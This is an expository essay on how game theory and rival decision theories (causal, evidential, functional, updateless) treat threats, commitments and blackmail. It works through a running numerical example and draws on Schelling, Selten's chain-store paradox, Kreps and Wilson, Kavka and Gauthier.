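# Commitment and threat response in decision theory: do optimal policies converge?

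## Threats, commitments and three meanings of convergence

A threat is a promise to harm someone unless they comply. Ransom demands, strike notices and nuclear deterrence are all threats. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study threats mainly with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what it expects others to do. They largely agree on how threats work, but much less on how to respond to them. They disagree about whether sound reasoning leads every party to the same policy for responding to threats, or allows several policies, some of which lead to bad outcomes when used against each other.

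Threats differ from promises of reward in when the bill arrives. As Slantchev observes in *National Security Strategy* (2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, a promise costs its maker something when it succeeds, and a threat costs its maker something when it fails. (Warnings and offers can look a good deal like threats, and telling them apart takes some care, but a clear case will do to begin with.)

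### A demand for 4 units

The threatener demands 4 units from the target. If the target refuses, the threatener can make the target lose 10 units, but loses 1 unit itself by doing so. The threatener loses nothing by making the demand. If nobody makes a threat, both get 0, which is the baseline for measuring gains and harms.

| What happens | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
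| Target concedes | −4 | 4 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −10 | −1 |

Each number is a payoff, which measures how much a party values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. A threatener who values revenge or has a reputation to protect would have a payoff higher than −1 in the last row.

The harm must be larger than the demand, so that a target who expected the harm would rather pay, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off, so that it would rather not follow through. The harm doesn't have to be ten times the cost. Slantchev argues against the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives a counterexample in which the driver of a new car threatens to smash into an old one.

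We can find the outcome by working backwards from the end. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −1 by carrying out the threat and 0 by walking away. It cannot get the 4 units either way, and it gains nothing from the target's suffering, so it walks away. A target that can follow this reasoning refuses at the start and loses nothing. The threat is therefore not credible when both parties know each other's payoffs and neither can commit to an action in advance.

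According to Schelling, once a threat has failed, it has no deterrent value, and only an earlier commitment, if there was one, gives the threatener a reason to carry it out. Both sides would gain from calling it off. In the example, the target would be better off by 10 and the threatener by 1 than if the threat were carried out.

A threat is credible when the target has good reason to believe that the threatener will execute it. Credibility is a matter of degree. If the target puts the probability of execution at p, it expects to lose 10p by refusing and 4 by conceding, so it does better to concede once p is above 0.4. A sincere intention to execute the threat may not raise p that high. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds.

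### Why each side wants its hands tied

A threatener can make its threat credible through commitment, a step that fixes what it will do later or leaves it worse off if it does anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a man who wants to buy his neighbour's land cheaply, and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant next to it unless the neighbour sells. The plant would harm the buyer too, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The buyer then signs a contract to supply some farmers with treated sewage, with a clause that releases him only if he can double the size of his lot. He now has to build the plant unless he gets the land, so the neighbour has a reason to sell.

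The same device works with the numbers above. Suppose the threatener signs a contract to forfeit 2 units if the target refuses and it doesn't execute the threat. After a refusal, it now gets −2 from walking away and −1 from executing, so it would execute. The target sees the contract, compares −4 for conceding with −10 for refusing, and concedes. The threatener gains 4 units without having to execute the threat. Schelling points out that the more certain it is that a threatener would execute, the less likely it is that it will have to.

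A commitment deters only if the other side knows about it and the threatener cannot undo it. Slantchev requires both, and mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that retaliates automatically against any nuclear attack but does not tell the Americans. A secret commitment removes the threatener's chance to hold back without deterring anyone.

A target can use the same remedy if it acts before the threatener commits. If the threatener knows that the target has bound itself to refuse, it gains nothing by making a threat, and binding itself to carry one out would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. Schelling lists several ways for a target to protect itself. It can share the risk with others beforehand, as an insured driver does. It can be unreachable when the message comes. It can also appear too obstinate to heed a threat or unable to understand one, and he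 thinks real obstinacy or ignorance may work better than pretense because it is more convincing. A target that binds itself to refuse after the threatener has committed only guarantees −10 for itself and −1 for the threatener.

The threatener's commitment gains it 4 units that it would not otherwise have, whereas the target's commitment only prevents a loss of 4 and leaves it no better off than the baseline.

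### Policies, judged before and after

A policy specifies what to do, and with what probability, in every situation one might face. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". "Always refuse" is a policy, and so is "concede only if the threatener has visibly bound itself". One can judge a policy ex ante, before learning what the other party has done, or ex post, after learning it.

The ex ante and ex post judgements conflict for both threateners and targets. Ex ante, a threatener benefits from a policy of executing the threat after every refusal, because targets who know of the policy will concede. Once a target has refused, however, following the policy is worse ex post, because it loses the threatener 1 unit. A target benefits ex ante from a policy of always refusing, if threateners know of it and stay away. But if the target faces a threatener who really is bound to execute, refusing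 loses 10 units ex post, whereas conceding would lose 4. Decision theories, which are general accounts of what makes a choice rational, differ on which judgement should govern.

A best response is a policy that gives a party the highest payoff available to it, given the other party's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, in which every policy is a best response to the others. The example has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the target refuses and the threatener would not execute the threat, so both get 0. In the other, the threatener would execute the threat after a refusal, so the target concedes and gets −4 while the threatener gets 4. Being ready to execute is a best response there only because the target never refuses. Since both kinds satisfy the definition of equilibrium, the definition leaves open whether the target should concede.

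### Chicken and the Ultimatum Game

Arguments about threats often use two standard games. One is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each driver's best result is to keep going while the other swerves, and the worst result for both is a crash. Slantchev's notes contain a "crisis game" with this structure. If one side escalates and the other backs down, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If neither escalates, both get 0, and if both escalate, both get −5. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side escalates and the other backs down. In the third, each side escalates with a probability of one fifth and gets −0.2 on average, because the 16 per cent chances of gaining 1 and losing 1 cancel out, leaving a 4 per cent chance of losing 5. Slantchev then lets one side visibly destroy its own option of backing down before the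 other chooses. The other side backs down, and the side that committed itself gets 1.

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer is rather like carrying out a threat, since it leaves both players with less money than accepting would. Backward induction predicts that a responder who cares only about money will accept any positive amount, so the proposer will offer next to nothing. In experiments, however, people play differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16 per cent of offers, rejecting less often when the sum was larger.

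### What "converge" can mean

"Do optimal policies converge?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One meaning of convergence is agreement in advice, in which the various theories of rational choice recommend the same response to a single target facing a single threatener, given a fixed description of what each knows.

Another meaning of convergence is compatibility. The policies of agents who have each reasoned well are compatible if, when the agents meet, neither ends up executing a threat that leaves both worse off. Compatible policies can favor either side. A target that always refuses is compatible with a threatener that therefore never threatens, and a threatener that has committed itself to its threat is compatible with a target that pays.

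The remaining question is whether there is convergence in behaviour, meaning that learning, competition or selection pushes agents toward one policy over time, whatever they believe about rationality.

Even if every decision theory gave the same advice, agents who followed it could make incompatible commitments. Suppose every theory advised anyone who might be party to a threat to commit before the other side does. The advice has some merit, since either side in the example does better by committing first than by committing second. Following it, the threatener binds itself to carry out the threat if the target refuses, and the target binds itself to refuse. If each acts before it can see what the other has done, the threatener gets −1 and the target gets −10, the only outcome in the table that is worse than the baseline for both. This can happen even when the two sides have the same role.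 Two drivers in Chicken face exactly the same problem, and if both follow the advice and lock their steering wheels, they crash.

Schelling describes a version of this without threats of violence, in an imagined culture where saying "cross my heart" makes an offer irrevocable. Bargaining there comes down to making the first firm offer. If the bargainers write letters, the vow binds its writer on signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Two letters can cross, and then there is no sale. Schelling adds that each writer must consider that the other may already have signed, which discourages both from committing. Better advice would therefore take this danger into account, but it need not eliminate it. In the third equilibrium of Slantchev's crisis game, both sides follow the same policy and each policy is a best response to the other, yet they still collide one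 time in twenty-five.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, makes the point more generally, though he describes his claims as weakly held. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, but if they commit without knowing about each other, they can lock in a disaster for everyone. A large part of the problem is that they all reason in the same way.

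Compatibility can also exist without agreement in advice. Suppose a threatener thinks it rational to honour a costly commitment, while the target thinks rationality only ever means making the best of the present situation. The target gives in and loses 4 units, and the threat is never carried out.

Convergence in behaviour is a separate matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as game theory prescribes from whether the theory predicts what people do, and evidence on the second question does not settle the first. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played the Ultimatum Game repeatedly against strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and more likely to reject low ones. Their responses to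 low offers therefore moved away from the choice that working backwards gives for players who care only about money. This is evidence about what people learn to do in a laboratory, for the sums offered there, and it leaves open whether the responders were learning to be rational or only learning which offers to resent.

Selection may not favour a single policy. In the standard evolutionary model of Chicken, policies that earn more than the average become more common. With Slantchev's payoffs, a single population playing against itself settles at a point where a fifth of all choices are to escalate. If two separate populations play only against each other, one ends up always escalating and the other always giving way. Which population escalates depends on where the two started.

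## How classical game theory treats a threat

In classical game theory, the right response to a threat depends on who can commit, in what order, and who can see the commitment. It is found by backward induction, which means working backwards from the last choice. Nash equilibrium doesn't require this, so it allows outcomes in which a target gives in to a threat that nobody would carry out. Subgame perfection is stricter. It requires each policy to be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points the parties never reach. This matters for threats because the threatener hopes never to reach the point where the threat would be carried out. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, according to Econlib, an online economics library.

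### One target, opposite advice

The target refuses the demand for 4 units if nobody can commit, but concedes if it has seen the threatener commit. The threatener can commit by signing a contract to forfeit more than 1 unit if it walks away without carrying out the threat.

If only the target can commit, it gains nothing from committing, because it would refuse anyway. Commitment helps the target when the threatener could commit later, but the target then needs a much larger forfeit. The harm gives the target −10 and conceding gives it −4 less the forfeit, so it prefers the harm only if the forfeit exceeds 6 units. If the target signs a contract with such a forfeit first and the threatener sees it, the threatener makes no threat.

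| Who can commit | What the target does | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener, in view | Concedes | −4 | 4 |
| Only the threatener, out of sight | Depends on what it expects | 0 or −4 | 0 or 4 |
| Only the target | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Both, threatener first and in view | Concedes | −4 | 4 |
| Both, target first and in view | Would refuse, so no threat comes | 0 | 0 |

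Apart from the forfeits, the payoffs from conceding, refusing and executing are the same in every row, but the advice changes with the timing and what each party can see.

When the target cannot see whether the threatener has signed, backward induction no longer gives a single answer. If the target expects no contract, it refuses, and the threatener does best not to sign. If the target expects a contract, it concedes, and a threatener that has signed loses nothing because the penalty clause never applies. Either expectation can therefore be correct in equilibrium. Signing in secret gains the threatener nothing and lowers its payoff by 1 unit if the target refuses, so a cautious threatener wouldn't sign, but subgame perfection doesn't require that caution.

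### How to lose one's freedom of choice

Much of Schelling's work on bargaining is about the practical matter of whether a party can find a way to commit. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1956) considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a claim that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. The buyer therefore makes the claim true with an enforceable bet that forfeits $5,000 to a third party if the price goes any higher, and then only has to show the seller the bet.

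The third party is the weak point because, as Schelling notes, the seller can offer that person a modest sum to cancel the bet. The threatener's contract in the running example has the same flaw. Once the target has refused, the threatener is going to execute the threat, so the contract's holder expects to collect nothing. The target could offer the holder half a unit to tear up the contract, and the threatener would then drop the threat. The holder might ask for more, so the target would now have to negotiate with the holder instead of the threatener. A contract binds firmly only when its holder is hard to reach or there are too many holders to buy off.

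Other devices give the choice to someone else. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted a low offer. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may be bluffing, but the same threat is more credible from an insurance company, which has to protect its reputation for later cases. Publicity also helps, because a negotiator can hardly back down when any concession would look like appeasement. For the same reason, two sides that both fear deadlock may agree to keep their talks secret.

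Targets of threats can also benefit from limits on what they can do. Schelling mentions that England once treated paying off pirates on its coast as a grave offence. Pirates have less reason to threaten victims who cannot lawfully pay, although the law looks cruel to those victims. The secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, so nobody can make a punishment depend on it. Being out of contact also helps a bargainer who wants to commit, because news of the other side's commitment can't arrive in time to deter them. This works only if the other side knows that the bargainer can't be reached.

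A threatener can also arrange for the opponent to make the last choice before disaster. Slantchev analyses the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 this way. In his simplified model, the Soviets would have preferred to fight after an American military strike. The blockade left the Soviets to decide whether to run it, and they preferred not to, knowing that the Americans would fight if they did.

A threatener that would never deliberately carry out its threat may still be willing to leave the harm to chance. Schelling devotes a chapter to this tactic. In the running example, the threatener might take a step that carries a one-in-ten risk of the full harm while the target can still concede. The expected loss from the step is 0.1 units for the threatener and 1 unit for the target. The step is worth taking if it has even a 3 per cent chance of bringing a concession. The threatener can then take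 another step. Five steps carry a combined risk of 41 per cent, just above the level at which the target would rather concede. A threat that would not be credible as a single deliberate act becomes credible this way, but the harm sometimes happens.

### Twenty towns

A threatener that faces many targets seems to have another way to become credible, which is to carry out early threats at a loss so that later targets believe it. Selten examined this idea in 1978 with a story about a chain store, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells the story with its numbers.

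The store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the store earns 5 and the rival gets 1 from using its money elsewhere. If the rival enters, the store can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. The price war is the threatened harm, and staying out counts as conceding to the threat.

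Fighting looks sensible. If the store fights the first seven rivals and this deters the next nine, it earns 45 from those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing the market in all 20 towns.

Backward induction gives a different result. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival enters. In the nineteenth town a price war would cost the store 2 and could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the store shares there as well. The nineteenth rival knows this and enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the store never fights.

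The conclusion holds even for a rival that has watched the store fight every predecessor. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) trace the rival's confidence that the store will share the market to the assumption that the store's preference for sharing over fighting is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rival therefore learns nothing from past fights. Selten called the result a paradox because deterrence seemed more plausible to him. A real rival that had just seen seven price wars would probably begin to doubt the assumption.

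### What a small doubt does

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, put that doubt into the model. They allow a small probability that the store is of a type that gains from fighting. Rivals can't tell which type they face, but they see everything the store has done so far. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight, because sharing even once would show that it is ordinary.

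The running example is a case of their model once the target's payoffs are shifted and rescaled. Suppose one threatener meets a series of targets, each once, and each target knows what happened to the earlier ones. Call a threatener unyielding if it would rather execute the threat than walk away. When n targets remain, including the present one, the present target concedes if it believes the probability that the threatener is unyielding is above 0.4 to the power n. This threshold is 0.4 for the last target, as in a single encounter, 0.16 with two targets left, 0.064 with three, and less than 0.001 with eight.

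With ten targets and a 10 per cent chance that the threatener is unyielding, play goes like this:

- The first eight targets concede without a fight, because even an ordinary threatener has a reputation worth defending. They learn nothing about its type.
- The ninth refuses. An unyielding threatener executes, and an ordinary one does so one time in six, which makes the overall probability of execution one in four.
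- If the ninth target suffers the harm, the last target raises its estimate from 10 to 40 per cent. It is then indifferent, and concedes one time in four. That chance of gaining 4 units is worth 1 unit to an ordinary threatener, exactly what the execution cost it.
- If the threatener backs down against the ninth target, the last target knows that it is ordinary and refuses.

An ordinary threatener gains 32 units on average from the ten encounters. Without the doubt it would gain nothing.

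The doubt can be so small because it grows quickly when threats are executed. A target refuses only if it thinks the chance of execution is at most 0.4, so if execution follows anyway, the probability of an unyielding type is multiplied by at least 2.5. That can happen only a few times before later targets would rather pay, and a threatener with many encounters ahead of it will readily accept the losses. Kreps and Wilson show that the path of play is essentially unique, provided that nobody takes an execution as a sign of weakness.

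Milgrom and Roberts get the same pattern from a different doubt, which is that the store might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As rivals' suspicions shrink towards zero, so does the probability of a price war, but the fear of one still keeps rivals out. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that deterrence can survive even when every rival knows the store has ordinary preferences, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

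Targets can have reputations as well. Kreps and Wilson also consider a store and a single rival who meet repeatedly, where the rival too might be a committed type, one that enters whatever happens. The result is a war of attrition, in which an ordinary player gives in with a small probability each round and otherwise holds out at a loss, hoping the other will give in first. This requires both sides to expect further encounters, because a target that will face only one threat has little reason to take losses to build a reputation.

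### Bargainers who might never give in

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul applied the same idea to bargaining in 2000. Two parties want to divide a sum, and each has a small chance of being an obstinate type that will never accept less than it has demanded. According to Ekmekci and Zhang's summary in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (2024), at most one party has any chance of conceding at the start. After that, both concede at constant rates. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate, and this probability reaches one for both parties at the same moment.

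Each party concedes at the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. Suppose each demands 60 per cent of the sum and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. A party that concedes gets 40 per cent now, so it loses 4 percentage points a year by waiting. If the other party concedes instead, it gets 20 points more. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss when the other party concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year, so both parties concede at that rate.

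Both reputations then grow at the same speed, so any gap between them has to close at the start. If one party has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate and the other a 1 per cent chance, the second party concedes immediately nine times out of ten. If it doesn't, its reputation jumps to 10 per cent and the two continue as equals. The difference between two small probabilities of obstinacy therefore largely decides who concedes, even when both parties are almost certainly flexible.

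Ekmekci and Zhang add the possibility of an ultimatum backed by a court, an arbitrator or a war. A party with a strong case issues one whenever it can, and a party with a weak case may bluff. A party that could have issued an ultimatum but didn't therefore gives the other side reason to think its case is weak. In equilibrium, the option to issue an ultimatum can help a bluffer only if its initial reputation is neither too high nor too low. When the chance that either side has a strong case is close to zero, the option doesn't help at all. If opportunities for ultimatums come often enough, the party that has them gets only what a less patient bargainer would get.

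### Repetition without a last round

The chain-store argument starts from the last town. If the encounters go on indefinitely, there is no last town, and threats can be credible even when everyone knows that the threatener is ordinary.

Suppose the threatener repeats its demand for 4 units every round. Everyone expects targets to concede and the threatener to execute the threat after any refusal. They also expect every later target to refuse if the threatener ever fails to execute. After a refusal, the threatener can execute, losing 1 unit now and collecting 4 in each later round, or save the 1 unit and collect nothing in later rounds. It executes if it values a unit in the next round at least a fifth as much as a unit today. Targets foresee this and concede. The policies are best responses at every point, so they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

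In another equilibrium, targets always refuse and the threatener never executes the threat. Executing it once would not change what later targets do, so the threatener has no reason to accept the loss. Many other equilibria lie between these two. For example, targets might pay in every second round and refuse in the rest if the threatener is somewhat more patient.

The general result is the folk theorem. If the parties are patient enough, then under mild conditions any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each party gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the running example, the threatener can hold the target down to −4 and the target can hold the threatener down to 0, so any average payment between 0 and 4 is possible in equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts also find many equilibria in the chain-store game with infinitely many rivals, including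 one with a credible threat.

Unyielding types narrow the choice considerably, but only once the modeller specifies which types are possible and how likely they are. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a modeller could get any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they admit that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". Rosenthal had proposed in 1981 that each player assign probabilities to the others' choices and work backwards from those. This gives definite advice, but Kreps and Wilson point out that the probabilities are ad hoc. Their own model makes assumptions about information instead of behaviour.

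Trockel wanted to preserve deterrence without introducing doubt about payoffs. In his model, the store chooses its response before it learns whether the rival has entered, and the rival cannot see the choice. Fighting can then be part of an equilibrium even though everyone knows that the store would prefer to share. He considers this an equally faithful model of Selten's story, but that is hard to accept because the store can no longer reconsider once the rival has entered. The store has in effect signed the unseen contract, and as with that contract, whether the rival should stay out depends on what it expects the store to choose.

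When a target will meet the threatener only once, classical theory determines its best response to a given expectation about execution. In the running example, the threshold is a 0.4 probability of execution, whether that probability comes from a contract, a gamble or a record of past executions. But the theory doesn't determine the expectation itself, and parties with different histories can hold different ones. A target used to threateners who back down may meet a threatener used to targets who pay. The target then refuses, the threatener executes, and both end up below the baseline, although each followed a policy that was a best response to the parties it was used to.

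## What the rival decision theories tell the target to do

The threshold of 0.4 in the running example is based on the classical view, in which the target takes the threat as given when it compares conceding with refusing. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake when the threatener chose whom to threaten by predicting the response, but they disagree about what the target should hold fixed instead.

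### Four theories and two boxes

Decision theorists usually use Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, to explain how their theories differ. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

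Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Taking only one box is good evidence that the box is full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the expected payoffs as $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the agent takes one.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause. Its choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. Whatever the probability that the box is full, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, in which case the agent gets only $1,000.

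Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to replace both theories with functional decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and looks for the output that would have the best results. Just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, however far apart they are, an accurate prediction must match the decision it predicts. So when the agent imagines deciding differently, it imagines the prediction changing too. It therefore takes one box, by the same calculation as the evidential theorist. But it ignores correlations that lack this kind of link, such as both calculators happening to be pink, since painting one green would not change the other.

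Updateless decision theory, which goes back to a 2009 blog post by Wei Dai, has the agent choose a whole policy. The agent ranks policies using the probabilities it held before it observed anything, then does what the best policy prescribes for what it observes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies, but they mostly write about single acts because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

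Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, and a the act. An evidential theorist maximizes the expected value of V given x and a. A causal theorist maximizes the expected value of V given x when a is set from outside, so that only the act's effects vary with it. A functional theorist chooses the output of their decision function for the input x to maximize the expected value of V, letting everything that depends on that output vary. The first two theorists hold x constant as a fact about the world, while the functional theorist uses it only to identify which output to consider.

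### A letter demanding $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theories to a threat. A threatener has information that incriminates both itself and the target, and has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once the program is running, the threatener can't stop it, but the target can by wiring $1,000 within 24 hours. The threatener predicts the target's behavior perfectly, and starts the program only if it predicts that the target will pay. The target receives a letter announcing that the program is running.

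In classical terms the threatener has committed first and in view, and the target should concede. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree.

| Theory | If the target pays | If the target refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Concede |
| Evidential | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Concede |
| Functional | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| Updateless | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse |

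The zero in the last two rows arises because the target both lets the prediction vary with its decision and treats the arrival of the letter as unsettled. If its decision function outputs "refuse" for the input "letter", the threatener foresees this and sends no letter.

Neither step alone is enough to make the target refuse. An evidential theorist lets the prediction vary with the decision in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is still unknown. Here the letter has revealed the prediction, so an evidential theorist who accepts that the program is running will pay, losing $1,000 rather than $1,000,000. A target that sets the letter aside but treats the prediction as independent of its decision also pays. If it puts the probability of a letter at q, it expects to lose $1,000 times q by a policy of paying and $1,000,000 times q by a policy of refusing, so it prefers to pay however small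 q is.

With a perfect predictor, the functional theorist never suffers for refusing, because nobody threatens it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post drawn from his referee's report on the paper, complains that the theory therefore evaluates refusing by looking only at situations in which the target has nothing to refuse. He also finds the supposition behind the evaluation obscure. If the function in fact outputs "refuse", then supposing that it outputs "pay" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and there is no good account of what would follow from one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but they regard it as a technical gap, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. The gap matters little for the blackmail letter, because the target only needs to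 suppose that if it had decided differently, a good prediction would have matched that decision.

The case is harder when the threatener can make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly predicts payment with a probability of 0.0009. A target that would refuse then gets a letter 0.09 per cent of the time, and loses $900 on average. A target that would pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000. The functional theorist therefore refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the threatener has made a mistake and that the harm is now certain to follow. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as an example of a rate at which it pays, presumably a slip for 0.11.)

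Causal and evidential theorists sometimes respond differently to extortion. In another of the paper's cases, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to the homeowner in only two cases. Either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. An evidential theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites. Causal and functional theorists ignore the letter, because nothing they do about it affects the termites. If the probability of termites is 10 per cent, a homeowner who pays such letters loses $900 more on average than one who ignores them. This is not a threat in the usual sense, because the predictor has no power to harm anyone.

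### Binding oneself before the letter comes

A causal or evidential theorist who pays the blackmail would have preferred to be unable to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both theorists would pay to bind themselves to refuse. Someone sure to face the perfect predictor would pay up to $1,000. The theories differ over how late binding oneself is still worthwhile.

| When the target learns of the danger | Causal | Evidential | Functional or updateless |
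|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Binds itself to refuse | Binds itself to refuse | Will refuse without binding |
| After the prediction, before any letter | Doesn't bind, and pays if a letter comes | Binds itself to refuse | Will refuse without binding |
| When the letter arrives | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The middle row follows from the definitions. Once the threatener has made its prediction, a causal theorist can no longer influence it, so committing to refuse could only turn a loss of $1,000 into a loss of $1,000,000. For an evidential theorist, committing is still good news, because it indicates that the threatener foresaw a refusal and that no letter is coming.

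A target with enough warning and a way to bind itself ends up with the same policy under all four theories. A government that passes a law against paying ransoms before any kidnapper has assessed it doesn't need to settle which theory is right. The theories disagree when the target made no earlier commitment, either because it didn't foresee the threat or because it had no way to bind itself. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an argument for their theory. Commitments take foresight and often money, but their agent gets the benefit without either, because it acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting.

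Schwarz draws a different conclusion from the same agreement. His later post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* allows that a rational agent who knows what is coming might bind itself to take one box. On his view, however, this agent makes no decision when the time comes and only carries out a plan like an automaton, so it never becomes rational to decide to take one box. The same would hold for a target that refuses because it has arranged to be unable to pay. The two sides can therefore agree on what to do beforehand and still disagree about whether a free agent, with the letter in front of it, has a reason to refuse.

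### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

Philosophers first debated this in terms of the threatener's choice. A threatener whose bluff would fail must sincerely intend to carry out the threat. They disagreed about whether it can rationally intend this if carrying out the threat would be irrational when the time came.

Gregory Kavka raised the problem in 1978 in discussing nuclear deterrence. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) restates the conditions. A state can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The intention will very probably work, and the balance of expected consequences strongly favours having it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only add to the destruction. Kavka concluded that forming the intention would be right, and that some agents could form it, but that rational and morally good agents could not. They know they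 would have conclusive reasons against retaliating, and agents can't intend to do something if they are sure they will have conclusive reasons not to do it. To form the intention, such an agent would first have to corrupt itself, or at least lose sight of what it was proposing.

In a later puzzle of Kavka's, a rich and very perceptive donor promises to pay you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend at that moment to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink, so by morning you have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention at midnight.

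David Gauthier thought you should drink. In 1984 he had defended the rule that if forming an intention benefits you, acting on it is rational. In the case of the demand for 4 units, if the target concedes with a probability of one half, the threatener expects to gain 1.5 units from making a sincere threat (half of 4 minus half of 1). Under Gauthier's rule, the threatener should therefore make the threat and, if the target refuses, carry it out, even though by then doing so gains it nothing and loses it one unit.

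Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave up this rule and distinguished assurances from threats. Suppose a farmer assures his neighbour that if she helps with his harvest, he will help with hers. Once she has helped, he would gain by not returning the help, but even if he returns it he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. Gauthier's revised test is that an agent should honour a commitment only if it still expects to do better by honouring it than if it had never committed itself. The farmer passes this test, but a threatener whose threat has failed does not, since in the running example it would get −1 from executing the threat, against 0 if it had never made one. A rational threatener can foresee this, so it can't sincerely threaten. The toxin drinker passes the test and drinks, because even after drinking, the drinker is better off with the million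 dollars than without having committed.

Gauthier changed his mind because a failed threat gives the threatener new information. Before making the threat, the threatener reasonably believed that threatening was its best course. After the threat fails, it knows that this belief was mistaken, and executing the threat anyway would ignore what it has learned. Gauthier's new rule takes this later information into account, unlike his old one, which was updateless in spirit.

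The revised test has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with another harvest. Mutual help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing, whereas he gets 5 if nobody helps. An assurance is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to give one. But he would break it in the bad case, and his neighbour knows this. An assurance that he would keep only 80 per cent of the time is worth 8 to her, and she gets 9 by working alone, so she does not help him.

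Gauthier's account does allow threats as part of a policy. A threatener that plans to make many threats and execute those that fail should compare its position with the one it would have had without the policy. Suppose it demands 4 units from each of ten targets, and nine concede but the tenth refuses. If executing the last threat costs 1 unit, the threatener is still 35 units ahead, so the policy passes. If executing it cost 50 units, the threatener would end up 14 units behind and should back down. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the threatener. He holds that no rational agent can sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail. That seems to rule out the case Kavka began with.

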